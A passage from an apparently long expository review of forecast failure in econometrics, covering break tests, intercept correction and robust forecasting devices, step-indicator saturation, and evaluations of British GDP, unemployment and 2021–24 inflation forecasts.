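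Kreye and Sibbertsen applied their test to daily wholesale electricity prices from January 2015 to May 2024, adjusted for inflation. They found breakdowns in all five European countries they studied. The test statistics ranged from 92 for France to 263 for Denmark, far above the 1 per cent thresholds, which were between 16 and 34. The estimated dates all fell between late July and late November 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. To explain the breakdowns, Kreye and Sibbertsen point to the recovery in energy demand after the pandemic, which supply could not meet, and to tighter EU limits on carbon emissions.

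The results for five regional American price series were mixed. The test found a break at the 1 per cent level in one, at the 5 per cent level in another and only at the 10 per cent level in a third, and it found none in the other two. This is some reassurance that the test does not reject for every electricity price from the period. Squared errors rise both when prices move to a higher level and when they become more volatile, so the statistics cannot be used to tell which of these made the European forecasts fail.

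### Autocorrelation, repeated testing and model selection

Shorter-lived correlation between errors also causes false alarms, but how many depends on the test. For the forecaster who always forecast the mean, a test of whether the errors averaged zero gave a false alarm about 26 per cent of the time. Chow's test gives fewer because it uses squared errors, whose correlation is only 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the errors themselves. Its false alarm rate for this forecaster is about 8 per cent with four forecasts and 9 per cent with 20. To deal with the correlation, a forecaster can add earlier values of the variables to the model or use a long-run variance, as the breakdown test does.

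Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If an institution tests each quarter's one-step error separately at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false alarm in ten years is 87 per cent. Running Chow's test once a year on the latest four errors reduces this probability only to 40 per cent.

A stricter threshold limits false alarms but delays detection. To keep the probability of any false alarm in ten years at 5 per cent, the institution would have to ignore every quarterly error smaller than about 3.2 in the running example, instead of 1.96. After the location shift from 0 to 4, errors average 2. The institution would notice the shift after about two quarters on average with the lower threshold, and after about nine with the higher one. Tests that pool several errors can reduce the delay, but they still have to allow for how many times the institution checks the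 results.

Model selection could also cause false alarms. If a modeller keeps a variable that fitted the past by luck, the in-sample variance will be too small and the forecast errors too large.

In *Modelling methodology and forecast failure*, Clements and Hendry simulated data from either a small model or a larger one that contained it. They compared forecasts from the small model, the large model and a model chosen by a selection procedure, such as general-to-specific selection, which starts with many variables and drops those that are not significant. They did this both with constant parameters and with parameters that changed. When the parameters changed, the correct specification mattered more, but selection still had relatively small effects.

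Simple arithmetic helps to explain this result. Suppose a modeller with 100 observations tests ten irrelevant variables that are unrelated to one another and keeps any that are significant at the 5 per cent level. On average, the modeller keeps half a variable. Because the variables kept fit the sample by chance, they lower the in-sample variance by about 2 per cent and raise the forecast error variance by about 3 per cent. Chow's test on four forecasts then has a size of about 6 per cent instead of 5.

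With 40 candidates, the test's size rises to about 10 per cent, but it falls back to about 6 per cent if the modeller demands significance at the 1 per cent level. A search is therefore fairly safe if the modeller applies stricter standards to longer lists. Both this calculation and Clements and Hendry's result concern systematic selection, so neither covers a modeller who informally tries hundreds of combinations and reports only the best one.

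### Breaks in professional forecasters' errors

Economists also look for breaks in the errors that people make, as opposed to the errors of a model. One widely used regression relates the error in an inflation forecast to the forecaster's latest revision of that forecast:

error = a + b × revision

In 2015, Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko popularised a regression of forecast errors on forecast revisions, with intercept a and slope b. If forecasters used all available information well in an economy with a constant structure, a and b would both be zero. A positive b means that after forecasters raise their inflation forecasts, inflation tends to exceed the new forecasts, so they reacted too little to the news. A negative b means that they reacted too much. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a positive b for average forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and interpreted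 it as evidence that forecasters receive limited information. Other economists found a negative b for individual forecasters and treated over-reaction as a lasting feature of human psychology.

In *Professional forecasters do not commit timeless errors* (2026), Joshua Stillwagon tested whether a and b had been constant, using survey forecasts of US inflation for 1969–2016. He used a method by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron that divides a sample with m breaks into m + 1 regimes and estimates the break dates along with the coefficients. The survey article *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) adds that if some coefficients are known to have stayed constant, holding them fixed across regimes can make the estimates more precise and the tests more powerful.

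According to Tabor's *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a review of recent research, Stillwagon found that average forecasts reacted too little only after 1999. In earlier regimes b was insignificant, but a was significant and changed over time, so forecasters were wrong on average by different amounts in different periods. For individual forecasters, b was negative and significant at the 1 per cent level in every regime, which indicates an over-reaction that did not show up in the full sample.

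Shifts in the average error can produce such a reversal. Suppose b is −0.3 in each of two regimes of equal length. Revisions and errors both average 1 in one regime and −1 in the other, and revisions have a variance of 1 within each regime. A regression that ignores the regimes gives an estimate of (−0.3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.35, so forecasters who over-react throughout appear to under-react. A location shift in inflation could easily create this pattern, because after an upward shift forecasts are too low on average while forecasters keep revising them upwards.

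Other work also finds instability in this regression but disagrees about its timing. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor summarises research with Roman Frydman on the same survey for 1970–2021. Their estimate of b for average forecasts was 1.12 in the 1970s, with a standard error of 0.60, and 0.07 in 1980–2019, with a standard error of 0.14. When they estimated the break dates from the data, b was significantly positive only from the second quarter of 1972 to the first quarter of 1974. Stillwagon's positive estimate comes from the years after 1999. The studies use different methods and sample periods, but the size of the disagreement suggests that such tests are better at showing that a relation has changed than at establishing when and how.

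The *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* reports that Stillwagon's breaks line up with changes in the leadership of the Federal Reserve, and Tabor sees them as evidence that forecasters face changes nobody could have foreseen. The 1999 break fits the claim about leadership poorly, because Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006. Tabor, Frydman and Stillwagon also have similar outlooks. In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) had already reported unstable coefficients for individual forecasters and argued that this instability contradicted eight standard accounts of how people form expectations, five behavioural and three based on rational expectations.

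Unstable coefficients do not prove that the changes were unforeseeable. As Tabor acknowledges, Ina Hajdini and André Kurmann have shown that if inflation switches between recurring regimes with known probabilities, fully informed and rational forecasters will still make errors that do not average zero and are correlated with their forecast revisions. The errors may also depend on the level of inflation. The *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* describes a study by Eleonora Granziera, Pirkka Jalasjoki and Maritta Paloviita in which the bias in the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts was concentrated in periods when inflation was above 1.8 per cent. A break test could report a change each time inflation crossed such a threshold, even if the relationship between the bias and inflation never changed.

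## Comparing a model with rules that adapt quickly

When a test of forecast failure rejects, comparing the model with a rule that adapts quickly can help explain why. Some forecasting rules, which Clements and Hendry call robust devices, recover within a few periods of a location shift, while an equilibrium-correction model keeps forecasting a return to the old mean. If a robust device starts to forecast much better than a model that used to beat it, a location shift is a likely reason, because larger shocks would have made both forecast worse.

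### Two ways to adapt a model

Intercept correction means adding a model's latest error to its next forecast. Forecasters have long done this to put their models "back on track". In the running example, the model's forecast for the next period is 0.5y(t). Its latest error was y(t) − 0.5y(t−1), so the corrected forecast is:

0.5y(t) + [y(t) − 0.5y(t−1)] = 1.5y(t) − 0.5y(t−1)

Differencing after estimation, which Hendry proposed in 2006, looks quite different. The forecaster estimates the model in the usual way and then subtracts each period's equation from the next period's:

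y(t+1) − y(t) = 0.5[y(t) − y(t−1)] + e(t+1) − e(t)

The mean drops out of this equation, so the forecaster no longer has to know it. Setting both shocks to zero gives a forecast of y(t) + 0.5[y(t) − y(t−1)], which is again 1.5y(t) − 0.5y(t−1). Castle and colleagues show that the two methods also give the same one-step-ahead forecast in systems of many variables.

Suppose y(100) is 2, the mean then jumps from 0 to 4, and the next shock is zero. The model forecasts 1 for period 101 and the outcome is 3, an error of 2. For period 102 the model forecasts 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Adding the error of 2 raises this to 3.5, which is the average outcome under the new mean. The differenced equation gives the same answer, 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 3.5.

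At longer horizons, the two methods in this example still agree if the forecaster adds the correction to the equation for every future period. If the forecaster adds it only for the first period, its effect fades and the forecasts drift back to the old mean.

Some robust devices use no model at all, the simplest being the no-change rule. For a variable with a stochastic trend, the equivalent is to forecast that it will grow by as much as it did last period. Clements and Hendry explain that such crude rules can do well because the DGP itself produced the latest observation, which therefore already reflects any shift that has happened and the influence of any variable the forecaster left out. But that observation also contains the latest shock and is one period out of date. They concede that such a rule "does not really 'forecast'" and only follows outcomes closely after the event.

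### What it costs to adapt

After the mean in the running example moves from 0 to 4, the model's error is 2 + e(t) in one period and 2 + e(t+1) in the next. Intercept correction subtracts the earlier error from the later one, so the 2s cancel and leave e(t+1) − e(t), which averages zero and has a variance of 2. The corrected error is the same without a shift. The corrected forecast therefore has an MSFE of 2 in both cases, while the uncorrected model has an MSFE of 1 without a shift and 5 after it.

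The table follows four methods through the shift. The first forecast comes from an origin just before it.

| MSFE | No shift | 1st forecast | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Correction by the latest error | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correction by the average of the last four errors | 1.25 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
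| No-change rule | 1.33 | 5.33 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.33 |

No method avoids the first error. The corrected forecast is slightly worse than the model's at that point because it adds an old shock unrelated to the shift. From the second forecast on, the correction removes the bias.

Clements and Hendry compare robust devices to insurance, because they make forecasts noisier and help only if a shift occurs. In the running example, a shift of size s raises the model's MSFE to 1 + (0.5s)², while correction keeps it at 2, so correction is more accurate only if the shift is larger than 2. More generally, correcting by the latest error helps when the bias in a one-step forecast exceeds one standard deviation of the shocks. With a slope of 0.9, the mean would have to move by more than 10 for correction to help. In *Intercept corrections and structural change* (1996), Clements and Hendry had already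 found that corrections can improve equilibrium-correction models after a break, though they may reduce bias only by making the errors more variable.

Smoothing reduces the extra MSFE that these devices have when there is no shift. In *Robust Approaches to Forecasting*, Castle, Hendry and Clements analyse a class of smoothed devices, which replace the model's fixed values with averages of recent growth rates and recent long-run ratios. In the running example, a device that averages over four periods is equivalent to correcting the forecast by the average of the last four errors. Its MSFE without a shift is only 1.25, and its break-even shift is 1, but it takes four periods to adapt fully. If the forecaster averages over the whole estimation sample, the average error is close to zero and the device reverts to the original model.

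The best choice therefore depends on how often and how far the mean shifts. In this example, the no-change rule adds less error than correction by the latest error when the mean hasn't shifted, and it adapts almost as quickly when it has. For a more persistent variable, the no-change rule adds very little error without a shift. With a slope of 0.9, its MSFE is then about 1.05.

### What the gap can show

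A simple formula links the errors of the corrected forecasts to those of the model. Let r be the average product of successive model errors divided by their average square. If the errors average zero, r is their ordinary correlation, but a lasting bias raises it. Apart from small differences at the ends of the record:

MSFE with correction = 2 × (1 − r) × MSFE without correction

Correction wins when r is above 0.5. After the shift from 0 to 4, the average product of successive errors is 4 and their average square is 5, so r is 0.8. The other changes that earlier sections considered produce much lower values. This table shows each method's MSFE once y has settled into its new pattern:

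| Change | Uncorrected model | Correction by the latest error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Mean rises from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Slope falls from 0.5 to 0 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Shock variance rises from 1 to 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Every change makes the model's forecasts worse, but correction improves on them only after the location shift. So when a robust device forecasts clearly better than the model, this points more specifically to a location shift than a rejection by a test of forecast failure does.

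Correction can also improve forecasts when errors persist for reasons other than a location shift. Suppose that nothing shifts, but the true slope is 0.8 and the forecaster always forecasts the mean. Successive errors then have a correlation of 0.8, so correction cuts the MSFE from 2.78 to 1.11. Omitting a trend has a similar effect. An observer can often recognise these cases because correction would also have improved forecasts within the estimation sample, whereas after a location shift its advantage is new.

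If the robust device forecasts worse than the model, the evidence is weaker. It suggests only that no shift larger than the break-even size is still affecting the model. A shift of 1.5 would raise the model's MSFE from 1 to 1.56, but correction would still do worse, with an MSFE of 2. The size of the gap is more informative. If the model is right and nothing has shifted, correction should double the MSFE and so raise the RMSFE by about 41 per cent. After the shift of 1.5, it would raise the RMSFE by only 13 per cent.

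The comparison can also fail to detect two kinds of large shift. The first is a temporary shift. If the mean rises to 4 for four periods and then returns to 0, the uncorrected model and the corrected forecasts both have an average MSFE of 3 over the eight periods, because the correction is wrong when the shift starts and again when it ends. The second is an old shift inside the sample that has pushed the estimated slope towards 1, as in the simple equation that Castle and colleagues used for British GDP after the lockdowns. The model then already behaves like a robust device. In the earlier example of an ignored break, correction would raise the model's MSFE from about 1.25 to about 2.9.

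Correction can also have the lower MSFE by chance, especially in short records. If the model in the running example is exactly right and nothing has shifted, this happens in about 9 per cent of runs of six forecasts and about 2 per cent of runs of 14.

### British output and unemployment after 2008

Castle and colleagues used real data for the British economy to compare each forecasting model with a version of itself that they had corrected or differenced after estimation. For GDP, they estimated the models on quarterly data from 1958 to 2007, then made one-step forecasts of annual growth for the 14 quarters from the start of 2008 to mid-2011, or 13 for the models with several variables. For unemployment, they used annual data from 1865 to 2008 and made only six forecasts, for 2009 to 2014.

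| Variable and model | RMSFE as estimated | RMSFE after correction or differencing |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, autoregression | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| GDP growth, autoregression with dummies | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| GDP growth, VAR | 2.04 | 1.14 |
| GDP growth, VAR with dummies | 2.62 | 1.19 |
| Unemployment, VAR | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Unemployment, VAR with dummies | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| Unemployment, equilibrium-correction model | 1.08 | 1.37 |
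| Unemployment, equilibrium-correction model with dummies | 0.93 | 1.29 |

The results fit the theory well. GDP growth dropped abruptly in 2008, and adapting improved the forecasts from all four models. In the simple autoregression, correction reduced the average error from −1.13 to −0.10 percentage points. Successive quarterly figures for annual growth share three quarters of data, so errors might persist even without a shift. But correction also cut the autoregression's RMSFE by 31 per cent for quarterly growth, where the figures don't overlap.

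For unemployment, adapting made all four models' forecasts less accurate. The best model's RMSFE rose by 43 per cent, close to the 41 per cent expected in theory for a correct model without a shift. The RMSFEs of the other three rose by between 22 and 39 per cent. The close match with theory is weak evidence, since six forecasts could easily have given quite different figures. The four models also share data and forecast the same years, so they do not provide four independent tests.

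Castle and colleagues looked at two other periods, 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift. Robust devices forecast best in both, which helps to show that the earlier result does not reflect something peculiar to unemployment. However, the researchers chose these periods because they already knew breaks had occurred.

The unemployment forecasts showed no shift, even though growth and interest rates both fell. Castle and colleagues suggest that the two falls largely offset each other in their effect on unemployment. The comparison therefore tests for a net shift in the variable being forecast, and the absence of one doesn't mean that the economy was stable.

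The GDP results also depend on the choice of robust device. The no-change rule had an RMSFE of 1.61, hardly better than the uncorrected autoregression. The smoothed device that averaged over four quarters did worse, with an RMSFE of 1.80, probably because it was still adapting to the slump when the recovery began. An observer using only one of these two rules would have found little sign of the largest fall in British output since the war. The comparison also favours the devices in one respect, because it uses the figures available in July 2011. A forecaster in 2008 would have had to correct the model with first estimates of GDP.

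In another British example, the cause of the shift is known. From 1984, banks offered current accounts that paid interest, so people had a new reason to hold more money in them. Clements and Hendry describe a money-supply model that had remained constant for almost a decade but did not include this interest rate. Its one-step forecasts for 1985–89 showed the money supply falling in real terms during its fastest rise on record, and nearly all the outcomes lay outside the model's 95 per cent intervals. Differencing the same estimated model removed the visible bias, while correcting its forecasts by the average of the two errors just before the forecast period removed part of it.

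### Could fewer parameters explain the result?

Simple rules may beat a large model because they have less to estimate. Each of the model's many coefficients has some estimation error, while the no-change rule has no coefficients to estimate. Clements and Hendry list this as an advantage of such rules. If it explained the gap in forecast accuracy, a win for the rule would not be evidence of structural change.

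The objection is more serious for more persistent variables. Estimating k coefficients from T observations adds about k/T to an MSFE of 1, and the no-change rule's MSFE in a stable economy is 2/(1 + b), where b is the slope. With a slope of 0.5 this is 1.33, so the model would forecast worse than the rule only if it had more than roughly a third as many coefficients as observations. With a slope of 0.9, five or six coefficients from 100 observations would be enough. Many economic series are at least that persistent, so it is poor evidence of a shift if the no-change rule narrowly beats a large model.

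The objection has much less force against intercept correction, because a corrected model uses the same estimated coefficients as the original and so has just as many parameters. Correction does remove the bias from a poorly estimated mean, but with 100 observations in the running example that bias is typically about 0.1, far too small for its removal to make up for the noise that correction adds. Having fewer parameters also cannot explain two results from the GDP comparison. The VAR had some of the worst forecasts, and differencing it without changing its coefficients gave some of the best. The corrected autoregression forecast more accurately than the no-change rule and the rule that extrapolated the latest change in growth, although neither rule had any coefficients to estimate.

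The timing of the rule's advantage can also help show whether it comes from a location shift or from having fewer parameters. An advantage from having fewer parameters should appear in every forecast period and shrink as the sample grows, while a location shift creates an advantage that was not there before. An observer can therefore compare the model's and the rule's earlier forecasts, using only those whose outcomes were not used to estimate the model. In-sample fit is a poor substitute because of overfitting.

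### Forecasting competitions

Competitions in which researchers test many forecasting methods on thousands of series seem to favour simple rules. The third Makridakis competition used 3,003 series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*, and its conclusions resembled those of the first two. Clements and Hendry (2001), in *Explaining the results of the M3 forecasting competition*, report that simple methods did best, that averaging forecasts helped, and that the rankings depended on the accuracy measure and the forecast horizon.

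They expected these results, because their theory implies that robust devices should do well wherever location shifts are common. Exponential smoothing, which regularly does well in these competitions, keeps a running estimate of a series' current level and adds a fraction of each new error to it. Castle and colleagues point out that its designers meant it to deal with measurement errors, but that it is also fairly robust to location shifts. Castle, Doornik and Hendry entered a method of their own in the next competition, M4. They later looked for the general principles behind the methods that succeeded in it, in *Forecasting principles from experience with forecasting competitions* (2021).

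The effect of the forecast horizon also fits the theory. Clements and Hendry cite a comparison of the Norwegian central bank's model with a rule based on differencing twice. Over a single run of 12 quarters, the bank's model did best and the rule did worst. When the researchers divided the same 12 quarters into three shorter runs, each with a new forecast origin, the rule did best. More origins give a robust device more chances to start after a shift, and its noise adds less to the forecast error at shorter horizons. In the running example, correcting by the latest error gives a four-step MSFE of 4.84 with or without a past shift. Without a shift, the uncorrected model has a four-step MSFE of 1.33, so an unnecessary correction increases the MSFE much more at four steps ahead than at one.

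Forecasting competitions are weak evidence about structural change, though. Nobody knows which of the thousands of series had location shifts, and many series are short enough for the number of parameters in a model to affect its forecast accuracy. The results match the predictions of Clements and Hendry's theory, but short, noisy series with few shifts could produce similar results.

### When adapting gained little

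Stock and Watson (1994) found less encouraging results for adaptive methods in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, published in final form in 1996. They used each of 76 monthly American series for 1959–93 to help forecast each of the others, giving 5,700 pairs. One of their tests rejected constant coefficients at the 10 per cent level in more than 70 per cent of the pairs. They then estimated 16 forecasting models on data up to the end of 1978 and compared the models' one-month forecasts for the next 15 years.

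Some of the models kept their coefficients fixed after 1978. Others re-estimated them every month, either from all the data so far or from the latest 10 or 20 years, and some let the coefficients drift continuously. In 57 per cent of pairs, the most accurate forecast came from fixed coefficients or from re-estimation on all the data. Two-variable models with drifting coefficients were best in only 10 per cent, and their gains were usually small. Whether these results favour adapting depends partly on whether re-estimation on all the data counts as adapting. Such re-estimation did guard against bad failures. Fixing the coefficients of a single-variable model, instead of re-estimating them on all the data, lowered its MSFE by at most 4 per cent for any series but raised it by up to 16 per cent.

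These results contradict Clements and Hendry less than they might seem to. The drifting-coefficient models were designed to follow changes in slopes as well as intercepts, and changes in slopes often do little harm to forecasts. Stock and Watson also converted most of the series to changes or growth rates and included no long-run ratios. A shift in the level of a series therefore appeared in their data only as a brief spike, and even their fixed models did not pull forecasts back to the old level. Stock and Watson did not try intercept correction.

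Stock and Watson also ran tests that accumulate a model's errors and are good at detecting shifts in its intercept. These tests seldom rejected stability, and Stock and Watson inferred that intercept shifts were not a major feature of the data. This finding is harder to reconcile with the theory of Clements and Hendry, who wrote that there were "all too many location shifts in economic time series". For monthly American growth rates in those decades, the evidence suggests that slopes and other features changed more often than averages did.

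### Shifts planted on purpose

With real data, nobody can be sure that a shift caused the difference in accuracy between two methods. So in *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) created artificial series and added the shifts themselves. In November 2026 they published results for sets of 300 monthly series, each 144 months long. They made two versions of every series, identical except that one had a single lasting shift in its level, three times the typical standard deviation of the series. They then used three methods to forecast the last 18 months of both versions, so any difference in a method's accuracy between the versions came from the shift.

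The methods differed in how they used past data. A seasonal no-change rule repeated the value from the same month of the previous year. An automatic form of exponential smoothing fitted the whole history but could update its estimate of the level. A small neural network used only the 18 months before the forecasts began.

The seasonal rule lost accuracy only if the shift fell within the last 12 months before the forecasts, or after they had begun. If the shift came six months before the forecasts, for example, the rule would use pre-shift values for 12 of the 18 months. The neural network was almost unaffected by shifts before its 18-month window but did badly after shifts inside it. Exponential smoothing lost a little accuracy from any shift at least six months old, but it handled one exactly six months old far better than the other two methods did.

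The experiment supports the mechanism behind robust devices: how much a shift harms a forecast, and for how long, depends on how the method uses data from before the shift. The pattern of losses can also roughly date the shift. If a seasonal no-change rule has recovered and a model with a fixed mean has not, the shift is probably more than a year old. However, Sprangers and colleagues did not test a model with a fixed mean or an intercept correction, so they did not directly measure the gap between the two. They work for the company that makes the software, and they describe their results as expected. In the same article, they compared two small machine-learning models with simple statistical methods on real series from the M4 competition. A simple method was the most accurate in nine of ten settings, but they had not tuned the machine-learning models and did not examine whether location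 shifts explained the result.

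## Telling a lasting shift from a passing shock

Suppose the forecaster in the running example starts from a value of 2, forecasts 1 for period 101, and then sees a published figure of 5. The error of 4 is far outside the usual range, but the right forecast for period 102 depends on what caused it. If a passing shock hit the economy, y really is 5, and the model's next forecast of 2.5 is still the best. If statisticians made a mistake and the true value is 1, the forecast should be 0.5. If the whole error comes from a rise in the equilibrium mean, the mean must now be 8, and the forecast should be 6.5.

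The forecaster should therefore raise the model's forecast by 4 after a break but lower it by 2 after a data error. The forecaster can't tell from the single error of 4 which of the two has occurred.

### What the next errors show

If the forecaster leaves the model alone, the next few one-step errors follow a different pattern for each cause. These are the average errors:

| What happens in period 101 | Period 101 | Period 102 | Period 103 |
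|---|---|---|---|
| A passing shock of 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A published figure that is 4 too high | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| The mean rises from 0 to 4 and stays there | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The mean starts to rise by 2 every period | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The passing shock affects only one forecast error, because the forecaster sees its effect on y before making the next forecast. The data error affects two, because it first makes a good forecast look 4 too low and then gives the forecaster a starting point that is 4 too high, which makes the next forecast 2 too high.

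Ordinary shocks make these patterns harder to see. A first error of about 2 could come from a passing shock of 2 or from a lasting shift of 4 in the mean. The next error averages 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so a forecaster might diagnose a shift if that error is above 1. In either case, the forecaster would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. Averaging the next three errors cuts that to about 4 per cent, but takes nine months with quarterly data.

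A run of errors with the same sign is a popular warning signal. The probability that four errors in a row have the same sign is 1/8 if nothing has changed and about 0.91 after the shift in the mean from 0 to 4, so the run is about seven times as likely after the shift. The sizes of the errors are far more informative than their signs. If the four errors also average 2, they are about 3,000 times as likely after the shift as without it.

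These figures apply only to four errors that the forecaster chose in advance. A record of 20 one-step errors with no break has a 77 per cent chance of containing a run of at least four with the same sign. Such runs are even more common in year-ahead forecasts, since neighbouring errors share shocks.

Forecasters can also hide the pattern by using intercept correction. The average errors after the shift are then 2, 0, 0 instead of 2, 2, 2, which looks like a passing shock. Castle and colleagues suggest that a forecasting agency could publish its corrected forecasts and keep a record of the uncorrected ones.

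### Faulty data at the forecast origin

The data error in the table lasts for one period. If statisticians instead made independent mistakes every period, each forecast error would contain the latest mistake minus half of the previous one. Mistakes with a standard deviation of 1 would raise the one-step RMSFE in the running example from 1 to 1.5 and give successive errors a correlation of about −0.2. A location shift, by contrast, makes successive errors alike.

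A lasting bias in the data is harder to recognise. If published figures are 4 too high from period 101 onwards, the average forecast errors are 4, 2 and 2. After the first period, they match those from a genuine shift in the mean. Only revised figures or a different source can show that the economy itself did not change.

Data revisions greatly affect measured forecast errors for output. In *Learning from forecast errors*, Bank of England economists Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) compared the Bank's estimates of current GDP growth with the first official releases and with official figures published three years later. Smoothed errors exceeded 1 percentage point only in the Covid period when measured against the first releases, but in several periods when measured against the later figures, notably after the financial crisis and after the pandemic. Revisions also change the level of output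 from which a forecast starts, which can make forecasts of annual growth less accurate for up to a year ahead.

Data revisions can make it look as if forecasters missed a lasting shift. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the Bank's estimates of current annual GDP growth in 2022–25 were 0.7 percentage points too low on average, but the Bank attributes apparent bias at this horizon largely to exceptionally large revisions. Errors in forecasts of consumer price inflation are easier to interpret, because statisticians do not revise the headline figures after publishing them.

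### Searching for breaks at unknown dates

So far the forecaster has known when to look for a break, but indicator saturation searches every date. The econometrician creates a dummy variable for each observation and keeps those that are statistically significant. Impulse indicators pick out single periods, step indicators pick out lasting changes in level, and trend indicators pick out changes in slope. Starting from the break, an impulse takes the values 1, 0, 0; a step takes 1, 1, 1; and a trend takes 1, 2, 3. With only one observation after the break, all three are the same variable, so the econometrician can't tell a lasting shift from a passing shock, just as with a single bad forecast.

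A sample of 100 observations has 100 possible step indicators, too many to estimate at once. Doornik, Hendry and Pretis (2013), in *Step-indicator Saturation*, analyse the simplest solution:

1. Add the first half of the indicators to the model, and record which are significant.
2. Remove them, add the second half, and again record which are significant.
3. Put all the recorded indicators in the model together and select once more.

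In practice, software searches many blocks of different sizes, because a shift may begin in one half of the sample and end in the other.

The false-detection rate is the share of indicators that the search keeps when there is no break. In theory it should be close to the significance level of the individual tests. Doornik and colleagues checked this on 1,000 simulated samples of 100 observations with no shift:

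| Significance level | False-detection rate | Average number of false steps per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.18 |

A search at the usual 5 per cent level would therefore find five or six shifts in a typical series with none. Researchers use much stricter levels, which makes real shifts harder to find. If the forecaster in the running example knew the date of the shift from 0 to 4, a test at the 1 per cent level would detect it about 28 per cent of the time after one observation, 60 per cent after two and 92 per cent after four. At the 0.01 per cent level, the detection rate after four observations is only 54 per cent.

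A shift is harder to detect at first when its date is unknown. When half of the step indicators are in the model together, the estimated size of each step depends on only two neighbouring observations. Doornik and colleagues calculate that a shift would have to be about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the shocks to have a 50 per cent chance of being significant at that stage. The search therefore has to drop the least significant indicators one at a time, so that the estimate of the true step uses more observations. Removing all the irrelevant steps multiplies the expected t-statistic of a shift that lasts 20 periods by about 6.

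A change in trend becomes easier to detect with every period. Castle and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples in which a variable's trend changed after 80 observations, and tested each new observation at the 1 per cent level. When the trend changed by four standard deviations of the shocks per period, the test detected the break at the first observation after it more than 90 per cent of the time. The test detected a change half as large at the same rate by the second observation, because by then the variable had moved just as far from its old path. With no break, the test gave a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time.

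### British inflation from 2021 to 2024

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that consumer price inflation would peak at 4 per cent late that year and return towards the 2 per cent target by the end of 2023. Inflation instead reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that slow reactions made the Bank's forecast failure worse. They accept that nobody could have predicted some of the shocks, but claim that large, growing one-step errors of the same sign held enough information to estimate the new trend, and that using it would have brought "substantial gains" over the Bank's projections.

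In a companion article that sets out the method in full, Castle and colleagues model the logarithm of the monthly consumer price index, including owner-occupiers' housing costs, as a straight line with occasional changes of slope. Because this equation does not use the latest price level, its errors behave differently from those in the running example. If average monthly inflation rises permanently from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, prices move a further 0.4 per cent above the old line each month, and the errors over three months are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. If a sales tax raises prices once by 0.4 per cent, the errors are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Growing errors in the price level therefore point to a lasting shift in inflation, while constant errors point to a passing burst.

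The forecaster first searches for trend breaks in data from January 2010 to March 2021, at the 0.01 per cent significance level, and finds ten. They then predict one month at a time. After a significant error, they add an impulse indicator for that month, which prevents the unusual observation from distorting the estimated trend. If the next error is also large and has the same sign, they look for a new trend that makes both impulse indicators unnecessary. The new trend can be a straight line or a logarithmic curve, which rises quickly at first and then flattens.

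| First large error | First and second errors, in standard errors | New trend | RMSFE afterwards, as % of the price level |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 3.2, 5.4 | Logarithmic, from April 2021 | 0.15, to September 2021 |
| October 2021 | 3.5, 5.3 | Straight, from August 2021 | 0.40, to March 2022 |
| April 2022 | 7.9, 8.0 | Logarithmic, from March 2022 | 0.47, to September 2023 |
| October 2023 | −2.7, not used | Logarithmic, from October 2023 | About 0.2, to March 2024 |

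The third set of forecasts is the most impressive. Using prices up to spring 2022, the equation forecast the peak in annual inflation and much of its fall, before the Bank had made most of its interest rate increases. Castle and colleagues admit that part of the fall was automatic, because annual inflation drops once the previous year's large price rises leave the calculation. The equation also slightly overpredicted prices from July 2023, and a Chow test on the full 17 months rejects constancy at the 1 per cent level.

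### How much earlier would the method have helped?

Readers can use the published coefficients to calculate what each version of the equation implied for annual inflation in December 2022. Actual inflation on this measure was 9.2 per cent.

| Latest price data | Implied inflation in December 2022 |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | 0.9% |
| May 2021 | 1.6% |
| November 2021 | 5.0% |
| May 2022 | 9.1% |

The method would have done little to reduce the Bank's worst error. In August 2021 the Bank forecast inflation of about 2.6 per cent for the last quarter of 2022, but the outcome was 10.8 per cent on the Bank's measure, which leaves out owner-occupiers' housing costs. At the time of that forecast, Castle and colleagues' equation implied 1.6 per cent. It had detected one break by then, but two larger ones were still to come. In November 2021 the Bank was forecasting 3.4 per cent for the end of 2022,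 according to the Economics Observatory. The equation still implied 1.6 per cent, because statisticians had not yet published the October price figure that revealed the second break.

By mid-December 2021, with the November figure available, the equation implied 5 per cent, which was more than 4 points too low but closer to the outcome than the Bank's forecast from the month before. The equation's advantage was clearest in August 2022, when the Bank forecast 13.1 per cent for the last quarter of that year. That was more than 2 points too high, while the trend equation was almost exactly right. This was partly luck, because the government later capped household energy bills, which neither forecast had allowed for.

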